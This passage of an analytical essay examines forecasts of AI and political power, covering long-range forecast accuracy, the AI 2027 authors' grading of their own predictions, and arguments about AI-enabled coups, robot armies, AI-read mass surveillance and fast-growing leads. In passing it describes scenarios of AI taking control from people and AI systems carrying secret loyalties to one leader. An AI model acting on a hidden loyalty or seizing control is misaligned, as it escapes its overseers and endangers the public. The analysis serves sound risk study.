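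To test how much "it almost happened" can change a score, Tetlock and colleagues replaced some actual outcomes with ones that critics thought could easily have occurred. Treating Iran as a nuclear power before 2022 increased the experts' advantage over non-specialists, but adding a nuclear war before 2022 eliminated it. Someone free to choose the alternative history could therefore determine which group scored better. A claim that a warning prevented disaster needs evidence from the time, such as a plan, a budget and officials who changed course and gave the warning as their reason. The data center had a plan, a price and Schultze's promise, but no agency much wanted to carry out the plan.

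### How accurate are long-range forecasts?

Studies of long-range forecasts show which kinds tend to succeed, though they can't settle which side was right about the data center. Mullins and her colleagues took 769 forecasts, each for at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents. These included the RAND study of 1964 and *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. The team rejected eight forecasts as impossible to assess, some because they contained words such as "perhaps", and managed to check 435 of the rest.

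Every forecasting method did better than uninformed guessing, and forecasts based on trends did better than those based on expert opinion. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than those for ten. Events were as likely to come sooner than predicted as later, so these forecasters did not generally predict events too early. However, the team could measure timing errors only for events that eventually happened. That excludes the forecasts that never came true, which are the ones forecasters are most likely to defend by saying "not yet".

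Muehlhauser found it hard to learn much from the study, which he had commissioned. He was not convinced by its method of estimating how well guessing would have done, and without such a baseline nobody can tell whether the forecasters were skilful or had only made easy predictions. He also complained that long-range forecasters rarely say how confident they are and have little reason to be accurate, because hardly anyone checks. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources the checkers found counted people aged 15 and over.

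Most of the mainframe-era warnings would not have qualified for Mullins's study, because her team required a clear time frame of at least ten years and Packard, Gallagher and Miller gave none. Her results therefore come from forecasts that were more precise than those of the data center's critics.

People in the 1960s could predict computer technology quite well. Open Philanthropy (2017) considers the 100 technology predictions in *The Year 2000* perhaps the easiest part of the book to evaluate. Albright (2002) reports that judges rated about 80 per cent of its forecasts on computers and communication as correct, but less than about 50 per cent in every other field. He attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967, when computers were becoming more capable and cheaper. Anyone who followed the falling prices had a reason to doubt that only large organizations would ever own a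 computer, but many forecasts about power assumed that computers would stay as expensive as mainframes.

Forecasts of military technology show a similar split. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, Kott rates a group of 1990s forecasts for 2020 as quite accurate overall, but with large differences in accuracy between information technologies and other kinds.

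Some political outcomes are predictable too. In 2022 Tetlock's team scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, specialists scored 0.97 and other forecasters 0.89. Border changes were harder to predict, and forecasts for just five years ahead scored 0.86.

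These numbers are less impressive than they look. The team chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance, and, as Tetlock and colleagues admit, it was easy to see that North Korea was more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear bomb. The samples were small, and the forecasters had little time to think. Still, the results suggest that people can say something useful about politics a generation ahead. This is easier when the question is narrow and its subject changes slowly. "Will computers centralize power?" has a slow-changing subject but is a very broad question.

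### Which AI forecasts can anyone score?

Amodei forecasts that, if trends hold, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" will arrive between January 2027 and January 2028. By mid-2026 he was again writing of another year or two, which moves the later deadline to mid-2028. A slip of a few months proves little, but readers can recognize a forecast that always stays two years away by comparing its deadlines instead of the number of years left. His deadline applies only to the technology, and he gives no date by which anyone will have used it to seize power.

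Forethought's warning about coups depends on AI that surpasses top human experts, so years without a coup before such AI exists don't count against it. Later years without one would be hard to interpret, because Forethought says precautions could make the risk very low. Anyone scoring the forecast would need to look for the earlier steps it describes, such as a head of state insisting that military robots obey him, or an audit finding an AI system with a secret loyalty. If armies automated widely and audits were thorough, but no such steps appeared, the forecast would look wrong, rather than like a warning that prevented what it predicted.

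Hadshar's dates are part of an illustration, so it would be unfair to call her wrong if no company like Apex AI appears in 2029. The account by Kulveit and colleagues is harder to score because it has no fixed date and no particular winner. Narayanan and Kapoor give a median outcome over decades, which somebody could score eventually but not soon.

Some AI predictions are precise enough to be proved wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025. None did. One miss at 60 per cent doesn't show that he was badly calibrated, but it counts towards his record. A common penalty squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. McLau's penalty is 0.36, while a forecast of 50 per cent would have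 received 0.25. The same list rates Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to judge.

### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then reaches superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's, during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI takes control from people, and in the other, a small committee of officials and executives ends up with enormous power.

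In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says AI 2027's overall timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, so the dates were never a joint best guess. He adds that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one but gives people specific claims to examine.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo, written in 2021 about the following five years, though the post's author also worked on *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022, so his dates were too late. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, the prediction most closely connected with political power, but it did not happen.

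In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares each measured change with the change in the scenario. A score of 1 means that progress kept pace with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Overall, the project estimated that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's speed.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
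|---|---|
| A score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company has annualized revenue of $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached that value by October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead | The authors estimate a lead of 0 to 2 months |

The 65 per cent figure depends on how the authors averaged the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, so they averaged by category to keep compute from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. The score for the length of programming task that AI can handle is 1.04 against a typical path from their original model, but 0.66 against the graph they published, which contained an error.

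Some of the measures were also faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems and found that at least 59 per cent had flawed tests that rejected correct answers, so part of the shortfall on that benchmark may come from the tests. The prediction about how much AI speeds up research also got a low grade. One author said in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the effect's size, not because the effect had grown more slowly than expected.

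In the scenario, the decisive year began about 1.75 years after publication. Dividing by the 65 per cent figure gives 2.7 years, which moves the start of that year to late 2027 and its end to mid-2029. The revised estimate also allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, and put the period between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This was still sooner than Lifland's own median at the time, which put full automation of coding in the early 2030s.

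This is much better than saying "not yet", because it gives new deadlines and shows the calculation. But the calculation turns every shortfall into a delay. A score of 0.65 means a later date and 0.3 means a later date still, so no score can show that the scenario was heading in the wrong direction. The method includes a separate check for that, which put most of the qualitative predictions on pace, but it relies much more on the authors' own judgement.

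Not everything happened later than the scenario predicted. It gave the leading company annualized revenue of $55 billion for 2026, and Reuters reported in August, citing a source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

Most of the predictions that *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* could grade were about capability and money. A reader pointed out in a comment on the LessWrong copy that nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes wrong. Forecasters can also agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they imply. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that some people expect human-level AI to take a long time because they think benchmarks measure progress towards it poorly, not because they expect scores to rise slowly.

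The leading company's margin over its rivals bears most directly on power, and it was much smaller than the scenario assumed. This doesn't refute the warnings about a runaway leader, since MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a lead to grow only once AI does much of the research. Scorers can measure the margin every year. If AI takes over that research and the top companies are still within two months of one another, the mechanism behind the warnings will have failed, and the forecast can't be defended as merely early.

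## Does AI differ enough that the old mistakes would no longer be mistakes?

Comparing AI forecasts with those of the 1960s assumes that AI resembles the mainframe in the ways that matter for power. A mainframe could print a tax bill, but people had to collect the money and arrest anyone who refused to pay. If AI systems and robots could do those jobs, whoever commanded them might hold power without relying on people to enforce their orders, and it would no longer be a mistake to infer that controlling the machines gives someone power. AI can also read material that older computers only stored, and it may speed up its own development.

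### If rulers no longer need people

Forethought and Hadshar both argue that AI could free rulers from depending on human supporters. A forum post, *Is democracy a fad?*, applies the same idea to the future of democracy. Spelled out, the argument has six premises:

1. Rulers need many people to fight, administer and produce.
2. People get political power from being able to refuse.
3. AI and robots become able to do this work well and cheaply.
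4. Governments and firms put them in people's place, including in armies and police forces.
5. The machines obey whoever controls them.
6. Nobody else has the means to stop that person.

Few people would dispute that rulers need other people's cooperation. In a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that seized power by force but handed the country back to more democratic rule because discontent was so widespread.

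It is harder to show that being needed gives people political power. According to the post *Is democracy a fad?*, nearly all states were dictatorships for about 5,000 years. Those rulers needed peasants and soldiers at least as much as modern governments do, yet the peasants had no vote. People must also be able to withhold their work or service together. Drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the post suggests that industrialization made this easier by bringing workers into cities, creating mass armies and linking factories so closely that one stoppage could hold up many others. It adds that such theories are very hard to confirm, and *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* notes that no single theory of what caused democracy is accepted.

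*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the research on why elites shared power. Their need for soldiers is a fairly well-supported explanation, since most European laws granting universal suffrage were passed around the time of major wars. Employers' need for educated workers is a weaker explanation, because schooling took decades to produce returns and any one factory owner gained little from it. Fear of armed revolt had the least support in the review. Well-armed populations are not noticeably more democratic, and Libyans, who owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, still needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi.

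However, von Knebel excluded democracies that began in revolution, which may make fear of revolt look less important than it was. Gun ownership is also a poor guide to strikes, which can frighten a government without anyone firing a shot.

The argument also needs a stronger assumption, that courts, habits and beliefs cannot sustain a democracy by themselves. If they could, democracy might survive after machines had taken over the work. Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments depend less on taxpayers. Von Knebel observes that the Gulf states stayed authoritarian as they grew rich. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, but it still needs Norwegians as soldiers and officials. The assumption has not been fully tested, because no country has yet had a government that needs hardly anyone.

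### How much work would machines have to take over?

Estimates of when AI could do all human work depend heavily on how the question is worded. Hadshar reports that in the survey where AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of AI automating all human tasks by 2047, the equivalent date for all human occupations was 2116. Robots add further uncertainty. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1, but adds that matching people at every task would require significant technical progress.

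Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explains why AI might displace people more thoroughly than earlier machines did. Industrial machines took over certain physical tasks, and workers moved to jobs that required more thought. If AI takes over the thinking as well, there may be no jobs left for them to move to. He contrasts this with Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who expected in 2023 that AI would lower many people's wages without causing mass joblessness. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Carvalho describes his scenario as an unlikely extreme and accepts that AI may be no different from earlier machines.

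A leader wouldn't have to replace everyone, though. Suppose an illegal order needs 100 people to cooperate, each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that all 100 comply is 0.9^100, or about 0.003 per cent. If machines replace 90 of them, the chance rises to 35 per cent, and with three people left it is 73 per cent.

These invented figures exaggerate the effect, because real plotters can often work around a refusal and people are influenced by what their colleagues do. The ten people who remain could also demand more from the leader, who could not act without them. Still, the example shows why partial automation could matter, and why its effect depends on whose jobs are automated. Mainframes took over a lot of clerical work but did not replace the soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order.

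### Who could still say no?

Armies and governments would have to choose to replace those people with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such changes to take decades, while Forethought expects military competition to speed them up. Davidson thinks it might be completely legal under current American law to program military robots to obey only the commander-in-chief. But Congress could change the law or refuse to pay for the robots, and either would be easier before the army bought them.

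The machines would then have to obey, which is uncertain for the reliability reasons already given. Replacing people also makes mistakes harder to catch. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's paper pointed out that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it, because he can't easily use people to control it.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. It holds that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense, because a government can put a disloyal official on trial but can't frighten a language model with prison. This is a good reason to doubt that a dictator could control AI the way he controls people, but it doesn't show that he would fail to control it. Developers shape a model's behaviour by training it, and a system without ambitions or a family to protect might be easier to command.

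Replacing workers could also pass their power to refuse to the companies that supply the AI. Carvalho suggests that the leading AI companies might be able to cause something like a national strike by denying a country access to their systems. A president who replaced his civil service with rented AI would depend on a supplier instead of on thousands of officials. One company might be easier to coerce, and the US government did make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, but the president would still depend on the supplier until he could run the systems himself.

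Rivals with AI might stop him too. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about Anthropic's Mythos model, predicts that competitors' models will soon have similar abilities, and that open-weight models eventually will too. That would make it harder for one group to dominate everyone else, but the post gives more weight to the risk that fewer people would then be needed to disrupt important digital systems at a critical moment. A rival also needs more than a good model. A court that uses AI to detect an illegal order, for example, still needs people or machines to enforce its ruling.

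So the argument from labour is coherent, but it describes a world that does not yet exist. Its weakest claims are that democracy needs ordinary people to be able to refuse, and that leaders could put obedient machines in the right jobs before anyone stopped them.

### Reading what nobody had time to read

AI doesn't need to replace soldiers to read, watch and listen, so these abilities could affect power much sooner. A mainframe could sort a million records by postcode, but people still had to read the letters and listen to the telephone calls. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people full-time in 1989, in a country of about 16 million, and relied on many more informants.

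Suppose a government can obtain 10,000 words a day from each of 10 million people. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours can read 120,000 words, or one day's words from 12 people, so the government would need about 833,000 readers. If a model could read a million words for ten cents (an invented price), reading everything for a day would cost $10,000, the same as paying 50 readers $200 each.

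Conversations and recordings that were useless in bulk, including some from years earlier, could then become evidence against particular people. The re-identification studies suggest that this could happen even with text that has no names on it. Anyone who said something because they assumed nobody would ever bother to read it could turn out to be wrong.

By making it easy to read large amounts of text, AI could strengthen a government that still relied on human police. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reviews research on how authoritarian governments last, and finds that they combine targeted repression with less violent methods, such as manipulating information. Fear of being caught, for example by cameras at protests, can deter opposition, so a government that could read everything might need to arrest fewer people.

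Getting access to the material is still difficult, however, and a model that misreads jokes or slang will flag many innocent people. Automated reading also helps those who investigate the powerful. More than 370 journalists worked on the Panama Papers, a leak of 11.5 million documents about offshore companies that news organizations began publishing in 2016. A few reporters with a good model might do much of that work today. But governments and large companies will probably gain most of the advantage, because they already hold the records, while journalists have to wait for a leak.

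### Could a lead grow too fast for anyone to respond?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the past century's scientific and technological changes happening while people were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Technology would move ten times as fast relative to the people deciding what to do about it. Institutions also have fixed delays. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they had to give 15 days' notice.

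Delays of this kind would also hold up the leader. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. If a share *b* of a project's time goes on steps AI can't speed up, and AI does everything else *k* times as fast, the whole project runs 1 / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/*k*) times as fast.

| Share of time that AI can't speed up | Overall speed if AI does the rest 100 times as fast |
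|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 20% | 4.8 times |
| 5% | 16.8 times |
| 1% | 50.3 times |

Fitting a century of progress into ten years would require the slow steps to take up no more than about 9 per cent of the time. Researchers could partly get round this limit by running more experiments at once or designing projects that need fewer. But they can't do this everywhere. A company that had designed a better weapon, for example, would still have to build a factory to make it.

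Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI has begun to speed up AI research. Forethought points out that companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and that in 2025 no rule required the companies to disclose publicly what those models could do. If one company had begun to pull away, the gap between the top companies should have widened. The AI Futures Project estimated that the lead in 2025 was two months at most, though an advantage in unreleased models might not be visible to outsiders.

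Faster research wouldn't by itself give anyone a lasting advantage. Hadshar notes that competitors might start their own intelligence explosions soon after the leader's, and that the lead would become permanent only if competitors were far enough behind or the leader's first gains were very large. Forethought adds that a leader might extend its advantage by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on rivals or sabotaging rivals. Governments could intervene in some of this, and quickly when an official has the authority to give an order. Passing a law takes much longer, so very fast progress would probably shift power from legislatures to presidents and ministers even if no company gained a lasting lead.

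### People have said this before

The argument from labour is older than modern AI. In March 1964 a group including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Johnson a memorandum. *The Triple Revolution* argued that computers and automatic machines would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour, and that the country would have to give people an income whether or not they had jobs. A national commission replied in 1966 that technology eliminates jobs but not work. American unemployment fell from about 5 per cent in 1964 to 3.5 per cent in 1969.

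Pauling and Myrdal's group also inferred that automation would end people's economic role, and they were wrong about the machines of their time. Their mistake is a reason to be cautious about the same inference today, but it doesn't refute it. The inference may hold for AI, which can do things the computers of 1964 couldn't, such as hold a conversation or write a program from a spoken request.

It would not be reassuring either if AI turned out to be like earlier technologies. Carvalho points out that the industrial revolution destroyed traditional ways of life and set off political upheaval, which advanced economies eventually answered with pensions, public education and unemployment insurance. He also gives the example of Japan's samurai, expert swordsmen who were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles and soon lost their place in society.

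The rifle is a better comparison than the mainframe for the argument from labour, because it changed whom rulers needed to fight for them. It made ordinary conscripts more valuable. Robot soldiers would have the opposite effect, which a forecaster who reasoned only from the mainframe would miss.

### Is the list of errors sound?

People who already knew the outcome identified the five errors from a single, mostly American episode. Anyone who searches a failed forecast for mistakes will find some, but those mistakes may not be why it failed. Other people may have reasoned the same way and been right. Hadshar credits the printing press with moving power from the church towards city merchants, and factory machines with moving it from landowners to the owners of capital. Someone who had predicted those changes from the machines alone would seem right today.

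One case is also weak evidence of how often such forecasts fail. If someone starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, one failure lowers their estimate of the chance that the next forecast is right from one half to one third, and a second lowers it to a quarter. These estimates are too low if people mostly remember the forecasts that failed.

The list of mistakes also applies less well outside democracies. South Africa's apartheid government kept computerized registers of people it had classified by race, and used identity records to restrict where Black South Africans could live and work. Critics there who feared official files had identified a real danger.

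Forecasts about the internet provide a further check, because they predicted that computers would weaken central control. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, who later testified to Gallagher's subcommittee, designed a communications network without a centre so that it could survive a nuclear attack. The internet used similar methods, and many people concluded that a network without a centre would be impossible to control. In February 1996 the writer John Perry Barlow published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, which told governments they had no sovereignty there.

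Governments found they could restrict internet use without controlling the whole network. In January 2011 Egypt cut off nearly all its internet connections by giving orders to a handful of providers, and China filters traffic where it enters the country. Billions of people also chose to use the same few search engines and social networks. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had warned in *Code* (1999) that companies and governments could rebuild the network to make people easier to control.

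Predicting who would hold power from how computers were arranged therefore failed in both directions. Mainframe-era writers expected power to gather around one big machine, while internet enthusiasts expected millions of connected machines to spread it. Both overlooked who could give orders to the people running the machines. The enthusiasts also felt safe because they found no central switch, much as Congress felt safer without a central file, and they didn't foresee how willingly users would gather on a few platforms.

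The comparison gives less clear support to the idea that early victories fade. The law that provoked Barlow restricted indecent material online, and the Supreme Court struck down its main restrictions in 1997. That victory lasted largely intact for 28 years, until the court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornographic websites in 2025. The internet is also another mostly American case with a well-known ending, so including it can't fully resolve the objection about hindsight.

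### Which errors would stop being errors?

If all six premises of the argument from labour came true, judging power by the hardware would mostly stop being a mistake. Whoever commanded the machines that fought, policed and produced would hold power, and the price and number of those machines would be a reasonable guide to how much power that was. Even then, the commander might not be the owner. For example, a company could own every robot in an army but have no power over the army if the robots took their orders from a general.

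It would still be a mistake to assume that surveillance needs one central file. AI that can read records at low cost would make this a bigger mistake, because a model can search scattered records without anyone first putting them into a common format. A new regime might well build a single file anyway.

Overlooking what people disclose willingly would matter most before anyone took power, while firms and voters were still choosing to adopt the machines. Afterwards, a ruler with obedient police could demand the data and would have little reason to offer a discount for it.

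The assumption that systems work as designed would become more dangerous. It is one of the six premises, and a forecaster who takes it for granted has assumed a large part of the conclusion. Human government staff may notice that an order makes no sense, and a ruler who replaced them all with machines would lose that check on the machines.

Anyone defending a safeguard would still be wrong to treat an early victory as permanent, since a leader would have every reason to remove the safeguard before his machines were ready. But a leader who treated his own early victory as permanent might be right. Hadshar points out that strikes and uprisings would have no force if people had no labour to withhold, and that a government run by AI could keep a dictator's values in place after his death. Church's warning of an abyss with no way back, which was wrong about the surveillance of 1975, could be right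 about such a regime.
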